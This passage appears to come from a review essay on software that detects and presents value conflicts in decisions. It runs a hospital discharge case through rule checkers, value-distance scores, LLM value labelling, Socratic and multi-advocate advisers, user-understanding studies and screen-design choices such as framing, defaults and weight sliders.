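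Feng, Townsend and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking*, tried this on nine systems, including a robot that dresses patients and a program that directs people through an emergency department. Eight people, among them an ethicist, a lawyer and a psychologist, wrote 233 rules and reviewed them by hand. The checker then found 20 conflicts that arise only in particular situations, taking less than a minute per system. The rule writers, who were co-authors of the paper but had not developed the checker, accepted all 20 as real.

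The checker raised no false alarms, but it could still have missed conflicts. It does not search for those in which no rule directly blocks the required action. *Solving Set Constraints with Comprehensions and Bounded Quantifiers* (2025) also reports a few bugs in the translation into logic, one of them caused by a name clash. A larger gap is that a checker cannot find a conflict with a rule that nobody wrote. In all nine systems, Feng and colleagues found that the machine could obey every rule and still do something the rule writers did not want, and they counted 38 such problems.

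In the discharge case, the hospital might have these two rules:

- When a patient who is able to decide asks to go home, discharge her within two days.
- When the risk of a serious fall is above 25%, do not send the patient home until a carer is in place.

The checker would report that the rules clash for a patient with a 30% risk if no carer is free for a week, and it could do so before she was admitted. This early warning is useful, but the hospital might respond by adding "unless the risk is above 25%" to the first rule. The rules would then no longer clash and the doctor would never see a flag, although the patient would still be losing her freedom for the sake of her safety. Whoever wrote the exception would have settled the conflict. To keep the decision with the user, the new clause should instead refer such cases to the doctor.

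*Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues, 2026) derives a system's rules from values, because a clash between rules does not by itself show which values are at stake. In its example, a network of sensors monitors the health of a high-risk patient, who asks it to stop and does not consent to an alert. One rule requires the system to notify a caregiver, and another blocks the notification. Because the designers recorded the principle behind each rule, they can trace the clash to a conflict between avoiding harm and respecting autonomy and privacy. So far the researchers have only shown that this is feasible in one case study.

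Even a complete set of rules needs rechecking. Autili and colleagues point out that conflicts can stay hidden until circumstances change, as when a drone's usual flight path passes over a new community event. A patient's circumstances change too, so if her sister offers to move in, the software should recheck whether any conflict remains.

### Measuring the distance between values

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz arranged human values in a circle. Values next to each other tend to be compatible, and values on opposite sides tend to conflict. Self-direction, which includes freedom, lies opposite security.

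In *HM-Req*, Pfister, Breu and Vierhauser (2026) turn this map into a conflict score for designing systems that monitor people. Each person affected by a planned feature chooses one of 56 specific values and explains the choice. The program measures the straight-line distance between two people's values on the map and rescales it to run from 0 (no conflict) to 1 (maximum conflict).

One example is a factory that wants to track workers by GPS in dangerous areas. A worker who does not want to be identified chooses freedom, and a manager who wants to know who was responsible for an accident chooses authority. Together, the worker and manager score 0.55, in the top quarter of all possible scores. The manager and a product owner who wants to protect workers' health score only 0.27.

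Pfister and colleagues call the score a naive baseline, meant to help people decide which conflicts to discuss first. They did not have the data behind Schwartz's map, so their distances may not reflect his theory accurately. In a survey, 16 of 17 researchers and engineers thought the tool would probably make conflicts easier to detect, but Pfister and colleagues have not yet tested whether high scores pick out real conflicts.

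They also warn that a low score does not rule out a conflict. One reason is that the score depends only on the names of the values, so it is the same whether the patient's risk of a serious fall is 5% or 80%. Two people who choose the same value score 0, even if they mean different things by it, as the doctor and the patient may with "safety". Two patients who both need the last rehabilitation bed for their health would also score 0. The tool's overview page can also understate a conflict. It colours each feature according to the average score of all the pairs, so a sharp dispute between two people will look milder if several others who agree with each other join the discussion.

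Evidence from everyday dilemmas suggests that a score based on distance would often be low even when the choice is hard. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, had two language models place 200 dilemmas on Schwartz's map. GPT-5.5 put the two sides at opposite poles in only 57, and Claude Opus 4.8 in 49. The others mostly set neighbouring values against each other, such as care for one person against a family's stability. Many of these would score low, although people find them hard enough to ask for advice.

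The score seems to suit the discharge case better, since freedom and safety are far apart, but it still depends on how the doctor describes the care home. A doctor who describes it as a way of caring for the patient might choose benevolence instead of security. Park and colleagues treat benevolence and self-direction as neighbours, so the score would fall even though the patient's situation hadn't changed.

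### Asking a language model to name the values

Language models can look for values in ordinary text, without anyone first writing rules or choosing from a list. Park and colleagues used them this way to select dilemmas for an experiment with users. Each of the 200 dilemmas came with expert notes on what was at stake. For each side of a dilemma, the model had to name the action, what was at stake, and the one value out of nine that most directly motivated the action.

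The two models agreed on the axis, meaning the pair of opposite poles, for 172 of the 200 dilemmas, or 86%. This count includes dilemmas for which both answered that no single axis fitted. Some agreement would occur by luck, so the researchers also report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for it:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa was 0.67, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. With 86% observed agreement, this implies chance agreement of about 58%, or roughly 115 dilemmas. Chance agreement was high because both models usually answered "no single axis", which accounts for 133 of their 172 agreements. They agreed less often on dilemmas in which a model found opposite values. Of the 57 dilemmas in which GPT-5.5 found them, Claude placed 39 (68%) on the same axis.

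The researchers then applied stricter filters:

| Condition | Dilemmas left |
|---|---|
| Both models chose the same axis | 39 |
| They also chose the same pair of values | 37 |
| Both also rated the fit as high | 25 |
| Both also judged the dilemma an everyday one, open to reasonable disagreement | 18 |

The researchers deliberately excluded conflicts between neighbouring values because the experiment needed clear oppositions, so the other 182 dilemmas should not be counted as failures by the models. The drop from 37 to 25 is more worrying for anyone who wants to use such labels. In those 12 dilemmas, the models chose the same two values but at least one model rated the fit as less than high, which shows that agreement between models does not guarantee a good description.

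The task was also easier than the hospital's would be. In 113 of the dilemmas, the experts' notes described a tension "between X and Y", and the prompt told the models to rely on the notes instead of their own reading, so the models were labelling conflicts that people had already found. *Discerning What Matters* (2025) raises the same concern that tests may make models look better at noticing morally relevant features than they are by pointing those features out in advance. In a real hospital record, the patient's wish to go home might appear once, among pages of blood pressure readings.

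Some evidence suggests that newer models cope with such clutter. Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, gave eight models 1,000 short cases and asked them to list the morally relevant features. They then added irrelevant details, emotional stories or unrelated chat histories and asked again. The number of features often changed, but the content stayed much the same. The lists with and without clutter averaged 0.80 to 0.86 on a measure of similarity in meaning, depending on the model, compared with 0.57 to 0.69 for lists from unrelated cases.

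Kilov and colleagues acknowledge that stable lists may still be wrong, because a model that gave the same generic list every time would look perfectly stable. Their measure could also obscure a serious omission, because it averages over all the features. If a model lists ten features and then drops one, the closest match for that feature might fall from 0.85 to 0.60, but the average would fall by only 0.025. If the missing feature is the patient's wish to go home, the software no longer has a conflict to report.

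### When the same story gets a different verdict

The way someone tells a story can affect a model's moral judgment more than incidental details do. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) collected 2,939 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Four models judged who was at fault, first in the original posts and then in edited versions that kept the same conflict.

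Small edits, such as changing the weather, altered 7.5% of the models' verdicts. That is no more than their ordinary inconsistency, since about 8.3% of verdicts changed when the models judged the same post again. Changing the point of view altered 24.3% of verdicts overall. The figure was 27.3% for stories retold in the third person and 21.3% for first-person versions without the forum's usual language, so part of the effect comes from style rather than from who is telling the story.

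The form of the request affected the verdicts about as much. Asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 22.8% of verdicts on unedited posts. Moving the same instructions to the system prompt, the part of the input that sets a model's general task, changed 22.5%. When the researchers let the models reply freely without instructions, 55% of verdicts differed.

One of the dilemmas resembles the discharge case. A man had questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea. Caffeine often gave her severe anxiety. The first verdict from three of the four models was that nobody was to blame. The researchers then replaced his closing question with a statement that he didn't think he had done anything wrong. This didn't change the conflict between her freedom and her wellbeing, but in all three verdicts he was now to blame.

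Van Nuenen and Sachdeva studied models' verdicts about blame rather than lists of values, and newer models have since replaced the four they tested. A model might name freedom and safety in both versions of a story but weigh them differently. Still, the results give a hospital good reason to test whether its software finds the same values when a case is described differently, which Kilov and colleagues did not do. For example, a nurse may write "patient refuses placement" where the patient would say "I want to go back to my own kitchen". The hospital could give the software both accounts and compare the results.

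### How naming the values frames the choice

A model can name values consistently and still steer the decision, because the names influence what the user thinks about. *Growth First, Care Second?* (2026), a study of language models' value preferences, prompts a model for the single most dominant value behind each option, in one to four words. For the discharge case, a model might answer "freedom" and "safety". The user might then overlook that the patient knows her neighbours at the flat and enjoys cooking for herself there.

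If the screen shows "freedom against safety", the doctor will probably ask how much risk the patient's independence is worth. If it shows "belonging against safety", the doctor may ask whether the patient could keep her friends if she moved, and a care home on her own street might then look attractive. Both descriptions are accurate, but they could lead to different decisions.

A fixed list of values narrows the description further. Park and colleagues left out hedonism, Schwartz's term for the value of pleasure, because it does not belong clearly to either pole of an axis. That was sensible for their experiment, but a hospital using their list would have no proper label for the patient's enjoyment of her kitchen. Their definition of security includes stability, which her own flat offers, as well as safety, which the care home offers by protecting her from falls. A prompt that allows only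 one value per option would hide the fact that both options serve security.

The names also affect the arithmetic, because a value that the software leaves out has a weight of zero. Suppose going home is also better by 0.2 on belonging, and the patient gives belonging a weight of 0.2. Freedom and safety then share the remaining 0.8. If *v* is the weight on freedom, going home is better when

0.3*v* − 0.2(0.8 − *v*) + 0.2 × 0.2 > 0

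This gives *v* > 0.24, which is 30% of the weight that freedom and safety share. When the calculation left out belonging, freedom needed 40%. A patient who gave freedom 35% would get the wrong answer from that simpler calculation, even if all its scores and weights were right. The doctor therefore needs to be able to rename the values and add missing ones before anyone chooses a weight, preferably after asking the patient what she would miss.

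## What the system says about a conflict: verdicts, arguments or questions

Once the software has found a conflict and named the values in it, it has to put something in front of the doctor. For the woman of 84 who wants to go home, the screen might show any of these texts:

- A bare flag: "This plan involves a conflict between the patient's wish to go home and her safety."
- A recommendation with reasons: "Recommended: care home. It lowers her risk of a serious fall from 30% to 12%, and staff would find her quickly if she fell."
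- The best case for each side: "For going home: she knows her neighbours, cooks for herself and has a 70% chance of six months without a serious fall. For the care home: that chance rises to 88%, and there is help at night."
- Questions: "What would she miss most if she left her flat? Does she know how likely a serious fall is? Would she accept a daily carer?"

Apart from its choice of names, the bare flag doesn't push the doctor toward either option, but it gives little help, because the doctor still has to find and weigh the reasons for each. A doctor in the habit of putting safety first can acknowledge the flag and arrange the care home as before.

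The doctor has to check the reasons given in the recommendation and notice any that are missing. Both reasons in the example are true, but neither mentions the patient's neighbours or her kitchen, and the text doesn't show how much weight the software gave to safety. The doctor could therefore agree with every sentence and still make the wrong decision for this patient.

When the system presents the best case for each side, the doctor still has to weigh them. This format works badly when one option is clearly better, because two paragraphs of equal length make the choice look close. It also limits the doctor to the options described, which in the example don't include the flat with a daily carer.

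The questions require the most effort, since only the patient can answer most of them. But her answers may include facts the software never had, such as her sister's offer to help. The questions fail if a hurried doctor answers for her.

The best output therefore depends on what the doctor lacks. If nobody has asked the patient what she wants, questions are most useful. If she has explained what she wants and is torn, arguments for each option may help her and the doctor think. If one option is clearly better by her own values, withholding a recommendation wastes time and could harm her.

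### An adviser that applies the user's values

Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor. The “Ideal Observer” Meets Artificial Intelligence*, proposed a system that gives verdicts. They start from the observation that people often fall short of their own standards. Someone who wants to recycle a cup may not know what it is made of or what happens to the rubbish in a particular bin. An artificial moral advisor would close such gaps in four steps:

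1. The user supplies moral criteria, or the software works them out from the user's answers to questions about particular situations.
2. The software gathers the facts that matter under those criteria.
3. It compares the options.
4. It recommends the option that fits the criteria best, and may rank the others.

Giubilini and Savulescu modelled this adviser on the philosopher Roderick Firth's "ideal observer", an imaginary judge who knows every non-moral fact, can picture them all at once, has no stake in the matter, feels no passion and is always consistent. Firth's observer would give everyone the same answer, but this adviser's answer depends on who is asking, so "you ought to do this" means "if these are your principles, you ought to do this". The term "artificial moral advisor" has since spread to other designs. *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial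 moral advisors*, for instance, uses it for systems that encourage reflection through questions.

The "if" matters in the discharge case, where the earlier calculation favoured going home if the weight on freedom was above 0.4. Displaying this condition, rather than only "go home", doesn't change the calculation, but it leaves the weight to the patient instead of hiding it. The values must also be the patient's. The doctor is the user, and a system set up with the doctor's values would apply the doctor's idea of a good old age to every patient.

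Designers would also put in their own values. Giubilini and Savulescu want moral experts to set basic filters, such as ones that stop the system from advising anyone to kill or steal, and they accept that these filters will be wrong in rare cases. They also imagine ready-made versions, such as a Catholic one for people who want to be good Catholics but are unsure what that requires. If a hospital used its risk limit as a filter, that could settle this patient's case before she had supplied any values, just as an exception in its discharge rules could.

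Lara (2021), in *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, objects that once the values are in the system, the user only has to accept or reject the result, without understanding how it follows from those values. If the system broke down, the user would decide no better than before using it. Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Ethical Alignment*, add that such an adviser could become an echo chamber for the user's existing views.

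Giubilini and Savulescu's partial answer is that surprising advice makes people think. Suppose the system advises a utilitarian, who wants to do as much good as possible for everyone, to give half their income to charity. The user might settle on giving a third, or decide that utilitarianism demands too much. Philosophers call the result of adjusting principles and judgements to fit each other "reflective equilibrium". But the process starts only if the advice is surprising and the user resists it. A patient who puts independence first has no reason to reconsider when the system advises going home, and a doctor who trusts the software may accept surprising advice as a correction.

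### An assistant that questions the user

Lara's alternative is SocrAI, an expanded version of a Socratic assistant that he designed with Jan Deckers. The user proposes an answer, the assistant examines it, and the user then defends it, revises it or drops it. Suppose the doctor proposes the care home because it is "the safe option". The assistant could test this in several ways:

- Facts: does the doctor know that the risk of a serious fall in the care home is 12%, not zero?
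- Concepts: does "safe" refer only to falls, or also to loneliness and loss of appetite?
- Consistency: last week the doctor sent a man of 60 home with the same risk, so what is the difference?
- The doctor's condition: has the doctor slept enough to make this decision now?

After the decision, the assistant could also suggest how to carry it out. Lara wants users to learn to decide well without the assistant.

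Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024), in *Rage against the authority machines*, defend this kind of design. They begin with two ways of learning that it is raining. A friend can say so, and the listener takes the friend's word for it, or the friend can point at the window and the listener looks. An "authority machine" works like the friend's word and an "inspiration machine" like the pointing finger. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

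1. To improve someone morally, a system must improve the person's motivation to do what is right for its own sake.
2. A person who merely follows a directive may act better, but their motivation stays the same.
3. A person who comes to see the reasons for themselves can gain both understanding and motivation.
4. A system for moral improvement should therefore inspire its users and not command them.

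Two of their reasons against deference, that it doesn't spread understanding and that it prevents practice, are close to the arguments from moral understanding and skill. They take another from the philosopher Iskra Fileva, who thinks that people owe it to their community to use their own moral judgement. Someone who always defers leaves this work to others, and an authority that is wrong may go unchallenged. For example, if fifty hospital doctors follow the same system, nobody may notice that its advice is sending too many people to care homes.

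The rest of the argument fits the discharge case less well, because Landes and colleagues want to improve the user, while the hospital needs a good decision for the patient. An inspiration machine is worth having here if it leads to decisions that are better or more the user's own, and philosophy alone can't show that it does.

Users may also avoid the questions in practice. Lara admits that many will find the questioning unpleasant and that only people who value an examined life will want to take part. Even a doctor who does value one may skip the questions if she has eight patients to discharge that morning.

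Landes and colleagues also point out that a questioner needs some standing to be taken seriously. In their example, a biologist laughs when a colleague who always jokes about her statistics asks whether she ran the right tests, but she has good reason to check when a colleague trained in statistics asks the same thing. An inspiration machine needs enough standing for its questions to be worth answering, but not so much that users treat them as orders. Hospital software that forecasts patients' falls accurately may have too much, because doctors could extend their trust in its forecasts to the ethical questions it raises, even though accuracy about falls is no evidence of good ethical advice.

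### Are questions neutral?

Lara says that SocrAI would be neutral about substantive values because it would test only how people reason, but his own account makes this hard to accept. He expects the demand for consistency, precise concepts and factual support to rule out many widely accepted moral positions by itself. He also requires people to justify moral values from an impersonal point of view that considers everyone equally. The patient's daughter, who thinks she owes her mother more than she owes a stranger, would have to defend that belief against the assistant's standard. The standard may be good, but Lara should then argue for it on its merits instead of calling it neutral.

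A question can also be an implicit recommendation. Landes and colleagues give the example of asking diners whether they are sure they want steak instead of vegan pizza. Asking a doctor "Are you sure you want to send her home alone?" would work the same way. A flat assertion can also start someone thinking if they treat it as a claim to test. How the user takes the output is what matters, and its grammar is only a rough guide to that.

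Even fair questions steer the user. Suppose a doctor is deciding whether a patient should go home or move to a care home. "Who would find her if she fell at night?" makes the doctor picture her on the kitchen floor, while "Who would she eat with in the care home?" makes the doctor picture her alone in a dining room. Both are good questions, but if the doctor hears only one, the decision may depend on which one it is.

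The consistency question has a similar problem. It shows the doctor that the decisions about the man of 60 and the woman of 84 are inconsistent, but not which one to change. The doctor could allow her more risk or allow him less, and the assistant's next question might determine which the doctor chooses.

The number of questions a Socratic assistant asks about each plan the user proposes also matters. If it asks one question about a plan for the care home but six about a plan for the flat, doctors will learn that proposing the care home ends the conversation sooner.

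Before buying such a system, a hospital could test whether its questions steer doctors' decisions. It could give two groups of doctors the same invented patients, show one group questions about the dangers of going home and the other matching questions about the dangers of the care home, and compare how many patients each group sent home. A clear difference would mean the questions were affecting decisions, even if they were neutrally worded. Asking questions in matched pairs should reduce the effect, but somebody still has to decide which questions match.

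### Giving each concern its own advocate

Another design divides the work among several AI agents. *Implementing a Cognitively Grounded Artificial Moral Advisor*, for example, describes an adviser that combines several language models. In a multi-advocate version, each agent would argue for one concern. The discharge system might have one advocate for the patient's freedom, one for her safety and one for her daughter's peace of mind.

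The attraction of giving each concern its own advocate is that none is dropped early, because each advocate has only one concern to argue for. A single model that has to weigh everything may rate the patient's love of cooking as minor and leave it out without the doctor knowing.

However, someone has to choose the advocates. If the patient's physical safety, her daughter's peace of mind and the hospital's readmission rate each get an advocate, the doctor reads three arguments for the care home and one for the flat, and may conclude that the care home has the stronger case. If every advocate runs on the same language model, their arguments may also omit the same considerations.

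Another difficulty is that the same value can support either option. For an experiment in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park and colleagues had GPT-5.5 write four replies to each dilemma, one for each pairing of two values with two options. In one dilemma, an exhausted employee must choose between going to a close friend's birthday party and preparing for an important presentation. Care for the friend supports going, because she is anxious about the party. It also supports staying at home, because an exhausted guest has little warmth to offer. Even when a reply used a value to defend the less expected option, human readers identified the intended value 88% of the time.

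An advocate for the patient's freedom could therefore recommend the care home, because she would go out more with help nearby. Designers need to decide whether each agent defends a value or an option. Agents that defend values seem more useful, because they can reveal that a conflict is smaller than it looked.

### Which adviser people choose

The experiment had 121 participants, adults in the US and the UK, who first filled in a 21-item questionnaire about their values. Each then read eight everyday dilemmas with replies from three advisers. The replies differed in whether the recommendation and the reasons matched the participant's measured values. For each dilemma, participants chose the adviser they would want to ask if they faced such a decision. The last column of the table applies the design to a patient who puts freedom above security.

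| Adviser | Recommendation | Reasons | Share of choices | In the discharge case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully aligned | The option the person's values favour | From the person's stronger value | 31% | Go home, where you run your own day |
| Decision-aligned | The option the person's values favour | From the competing value | 29% | Go home, where life is stable and familiar |
| Reason-aligned | The opposite option | From the person's stronger value | 40% | Choose the care home, where help nearby would let you go out more |

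The reason-aligned adviser led the fully aligned one by 8.3 percentage points (p = .006) and the decision-aligned one by 10.1 (p = .002). Park and colleagues suggest that people may want an alternative to consider, provided that it appeals to what they care about. This would be encouraging for designers who want to widen the user's view.

There are other possible explanations. Park and colleagues built the advisers around the option they inferred from each person's questionnaire, not around what the person would actually do. A participant who cares more about friends than success may still have intended to skip the party, in which case the "opposite" advice was the advice they wanted.

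Of the 121 participants, 107 put concern for others above success and status, so in half of the dilemmas the reason-aligned adviser usually gave unselfish reasons for choosing the self-interested option. One reply, for example, supported taking a better-paid job at an ethically questionable company to press for fairness from inside. The adviser's lead was larger in these dilemmas, so some participants may simply have liked a respectable reason for doing what suited them.

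The fully aligned and decision-aligned advisers recommended the same option for different reasons, and participants chose the two about equally often. This is only weak evidence that reasons don't matter, because separate readers who compared pairs of replies with the same recommendation rated the difference between the reasons at only 3.02 out of 5 on average.

In the last part of the experiment, participants considered using the same advisers for new tasks, without seeing what the advisers would say. They could also choose no adviser, which had not been possible with the eight dilemmas. For six tasks, such as apologising to a friend, dividing $1,000 among charities and choosing job candidates, participants were asked which adviser they would consult and which they would allow to act for them. For five other situations, they could have an adviser draft a message to a friend, which they would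 check before sending.

Participants refused every adviser in 12% of choices about consulting, 27% of those about drafting and 38% of those about acting. The comparison between consulting and acting is the most informative because both involved the same tasks. People with stronger preferences between the competing values were more likely to refuse every adviser for consulting and drafting. The third of participants with the weakest preferences refused in 16% of drafting choices, while the third with the strongest refused in 41%.

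The reason-aligned adviser also lost its lead. Among participants who chose an adviser, the balance between it and the fully aligned adviser moved 12.9 points towards the latter, and none of the three advisers was reliably ahead. People may care more about the decision itself when someone else will carry it out. But the tasks had also changed, and participants had to guess what the advice would be, so the study can't isolate the cause.

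All the choices were hypothetical, and the experiment measured which adviser people preferred, not whether any adviser helped them decide well or even changed their minds. Preference may be a poor guide to quality. Of the 95 participants who explained which adviser they liked best overall, 18 praised it as balanced or fair, according to the language models that sorted the answers. But GPT-5.5 had written every reply under instructions to argue for one option and not to mention the merits of the other. Participants saw three replies side by side, which may have made the whole exchange feel balanced. Even so, a hospital should not rely on doctors' impressions to judge whether its software is one-sided.

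### Testing models as moral assistants

Galatolo and colleagues measured the quality of a moral assistant's reasoning, dividing its task into two steps. The assistant first works out what a general value requires in the situation, for example that respecting a particular patient's freedom means letting her decide when and what to cook. It then checks whether each option meets that requirement.

OpenAI models wrote the scenarios and the sample arguments. Human judges, from a pool of eight people with at least graduate-level education, marked the arguments as good or bad. The language models under test rated the same arguments, and the researchers compared the models' ratings with the human ones. The tested models also wrote their own arguments, which a classifier, a smaller model trained on the human ratings, marked as correct or incorrect.

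When models wrote their own arguments, nearly all did worse at interpreting the value than at applying it. Arguments by Qwen 2.5-32B, which had the best overall score (62.19), passed 70% of the time on interpretation and 97% on application. If this pattern holds for hospital software, doctors should check most carefully how the system interprets "freedom" or "safety".

The pass rates are less certain than they look, because the classifier was right on only 75% of test cases. If half the test arguments were good and half bad, a classifier could reach 75% by passing every good argument and half of the bad ones. With that classifier, a model whose arguments were good 80% of the time would have a pass rate of 90%. The researchers also tested only open models that are now old, and left out models trained to reason at length before answering, so the pass rates are weak evidence of what the best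 current models can do.

In *The Art of Midwifery in LLMs*, Wu, Wang and Liu (2026) compared styles of advice by giving five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, four personas: a Socratic questioner, a comforting "guardian angel", a rational counsellor and a "virtue exemplar" that mixes the other styles. Each model responded to six dilemmas in each persona. In one dilemma, a doctor has a single organ and two patients who need it. In three scripted turns, the user described the dilemma, resisted the first reply and asked what the model itself would choose. This produced 360 replies.

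Here people did the rating. The lead researcher and a student who did not know the hypotheses both scored about 20% of the conversations, and the lead researcher scored the rest alone. They gave marks from 1 to 7 for six qualities, among them support for the user's autonomy, recognition of emotions and neutrality about values. The final score multiplies a persona's average mark by a measure of how even its six marks were:

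- Socratic questioner: 5.950 × 0.773 = 4.60
- Guardian angel: 5.917 × 0.822 = 4.86
- Rational counsellor: 4.022 × 0.777 = 3.13
- Virtue exemplar: 5.639 × 0.951 = 5.36

The Socratic questioner had the highest average score but came third when the ranking also considered how even its scores were. How well it did depends on whether an assistant should be good at everything or very good at a few things. A hospital might reasonably prefer a system that asks excellent questions and leaves the comforting to a nurse.

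The marking scheme also favours questions. It gives top marks for Socratic questioning under one heading and for turning a request for an opinion back to the user under another. A model that gave a straight answer in the third turn would lose marks for neutrality, even if the user needed that answer. The raters did not see which persona had produced a conversation, but one made up largely of questions is easy to recognise. Because the study used a script instead of real users, it could not show whether the questions helped anyone decide.

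## Whether users understand the conflict on the screen

Arguments and questions about a conflict help only if the doctor understands what the conflict is. A doctor who understands the one between the 84-year-old patient's freedom and her safety can do four things:

- Restate both sides. At home she keeps her kitchen and her neighbours, and in the care home she is less likely to have a serious fall.
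- Say what would change the answer, such as a daily carer at the flat or a trial stay in the care home that she enjoys.
- Name a value that the system left out, such as her daughter's peace of mind.
- Tell the forecast, such as the 30% risk of a serious fall, from the value judgement, such as that she would be better off in the care home.

Naming a missing value is the hardest task for users, because the answer isn't on the screen. A hospital could test whether doctors can do this by deleting one value from an invented case and counting how many notice.

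Multiple-choice questions make such tests too easy, since people can recognise an answer that they couldn't have given themselves. Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore mixed three kinds of question in *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, which tested users of FairAware, a dashboard that shows whether a program suggests job vacancies fairly to different groups. Some questions asked for facts, some asked what the dashboard would show if something changed, and the rest, worth almost half the marks, asked for explanations. For the discharge screen, a question about a change might be "If the care home's risk were 20% instead of 12%, would the case for going home be stronger or weaker?"

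### Feeling sure and being right

Researchers often just ask users whether they understood. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) lists studies that measured understanding with statements such as "I understand what the system is thinking". In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), which concerns AI answers to medical questions, participants reported how well they felt they understood when the answers might be wrong.

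The FairAware study shows why that is risky. Verheyden and colleagues had 35 human resources (HR) staff and 35 job seekers use the dashboard, then compared how well participants felt they understood it with their test scores. The correlation was only 0.26, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Felt understanding was more closely related to prior familiarity with fairness measures (0.51) or graphs (0.44). The median test score was 43%.

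Finding the right answer didn't prove that participants understood the dashboard either. Of the 70 participants, 42 correctly named the group that the program treated worst. Test scores did not predict who would do so, and the best predictor was time spent on the task. The dashboard displayed the lowest scores prominently, so people could pick out the group without knowing what those scores meant. A doctor could likewise identify the safer option on a screen without understanding why the patient might prefer the other one.

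Agreement is an even weaker sign of understanding. In *Demonstrably Informed Consent in Privacy Policy Flows*, Ma, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) asked 293 parents to review the privacy policy of a children's learning app, take a quiz on it and decide whether to consent. Of the 46 who saw only plain text, 8 (17%) passed the quiz, but about 82% later said they understood the terms. In the versions that let everyone consent, 97% did so, whether they had passed or failed. Before consenting, these parents saw the correct answers to the questions they had missed, so some may have understood the terms by then. Still, their consent didn't show who had understood, just as a doctor's signature on a discharge plan doesn't show whether the doctor understood the conflict on the screen.

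Explanations can raise users' ratings of a screen without helping them understand it. Kalff and Simbeck (2025), in *Explained, yet misunderstood*, showed 410 HR managers in Germany a screen that ranked job applicants, then a second version with one of three kinds of explanation. All three raised the managers' ratings of the screen. But managers who saw a list of the program's ranking criteria answered fewer factual questions correctly than they had with the plain screen. Among those with medium knowledge of AI, for example, the average score fell from 2.68 to 2.20 out of five. Everyone saw the plain screen first, so tiredness may have caused part of the drop.

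In contrast, *Interactive Machine Learning Interfaces for Disease Risk Prediction* (2026) found that most of the ten people who used an interactive display of diabetes risk understood it better than they thought. The study is too small to overturn the other results, but it suggests that users can also underrate their understanding.

Another drawback of measuring satisfaction is that a screen without the conflict is easier to use. A doctor may be happier with "Recommended: care home" than with a page that leads to an awkward conversation. Users can also trust a system for the wrong reasons, such as its years of accurate fall forecasts. Kostick-Quenet and Gerke (2022), in *AI in the hands of imperfect users*, consider ordinary usability tests of things like navigation and satisfaction useful but not enough. They want developers to also test how people actually rely on a system in the setting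 where they use it.

These studies all used questions with right answers. FairAware comes closest to a value conflict, because each measure of fairness reflects a different view of what fairness is, but Verheyden and colleagues did not test whether users could spot a value that the dashboard lacked. Doctors might do better on the discharge screen, since they know more about old age than most people know about fairness measures, or worse, because a familiar subject makes people feel that they understand.

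### Wording, order and defaults

The same forecast can look very different depending on its wording on the screen. The care home lowers the patient's risk of a serious fall within six months by 18 percentage points, or by 60%, or it raises her chance of avoiding one from 70% to 88%. All three descriptions are correct. "60% lower" sounds the most impressive, but it would also be true if the risks were 3% and 1.2%. Counts are harder to misread. Of 100 patients like her, about 30 would have a serious fall at home and about 12 would have one in the care home.

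Kostick-Quenet and Gerke list several biases that urgency can bring out, including weighing losses more heavily than equal gains and sticking with the default. They argue this rather than test it on discharge decisions, but wards are often in a hurry, so these biases could affect decisions there. Saying on the screen that the patient would "lose the protection of night staff" makes the care home look better, while saying that she would "lose her home" makes the flat look better. A fair screen describes both options as losses or both as gains.

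The software's tone matters too. In *Engineering Trust, Creating Vulnerability*, Kereopa-Yorke (2025) compares a Google chatbot that introduced itself as "your creative and helpful collaborator" with ChatGPT's plainer "What can I help with?", and argues that such choices make software seem more or less authoritative. Kereopa-Yorke analysed screens and did not test users. Even so, "I recommend the care home" sounds like a colleague's opinion, whereas "The care home scores higher under the hospital's weights" makes it clear to the doctor that the score reflects the hospital's judgement.

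A hurried doctor may read only the first option. Designers can place the options side by side or change their order from patient to patient, so that neither is favored across the ward. But changing the order makes the screen slower to scan, and one option still comes first on any given screen.

Preselecting an option influences the doctor more, because the doctor can accept it by doing nothing. Leaving every box empty isn't neutral either, because the patient then stays in hospital, which has its own risks. The screen should therefore offer "not decided yet" as an option, with a date for reviewing the plan.

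### Two kinds of uncertainty

If the 30% forecast could be anywhere between 24% and 36%, and the care home's 12% is firm, going home adds between 12 and 24 percentage points of risk. In the earlier calculation, a patient who regarded a serious fall as six times as bad as six months at home is good was slightly better off in the care home, because 0.18 × 6 = 1.08, which is more than 1. At the low end of the range, 0.12 × 6 = 0.72, so she would be better off at home. For a patient who regards a fall as only three times as bad, even the high end gives 0.24 × 3 = 0.72, so the uncertainty doesn't change which option is better for her.

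The screen should show the forecast range and, if the patient has given her view, whether any figure within that range would change the answer. It should not combine the range with the patient's indecision in a single figure, such as "confidence in care home: 85%", because the doctor couldn't tell whether the missing 15% came from an uncertain forecast or an undecided patient. More data might narrow the forecast range, but the doctor would need to talk with the patient about her indecision.

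Displaying uncertainty may not make people feel better informed. *Beyond Predictions* (2025) compared ways of telling users about an AI's confidence and weaknesses, and found no significant difference between groups in how well users said they understood the AI. This result does not show that the displays failed, because how well people think they understand something is a poor measure of how well they do.

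### Sliders for weights

A slider for each value seems to give the user control, but it can conceal the trade-off. Suppose the discharge screen has one slider for freedom and one for safety, each from 0 to 100, and the software turns them into weights by dividing each by their total. Under the earlier scores, going home is better if freedom has more than 0.4 of the weight. If *f* and *s* are the two settings, the condition is

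*f* / (*f* + *s*) > 0.4, which simplifies to *s* < 1.5*f*

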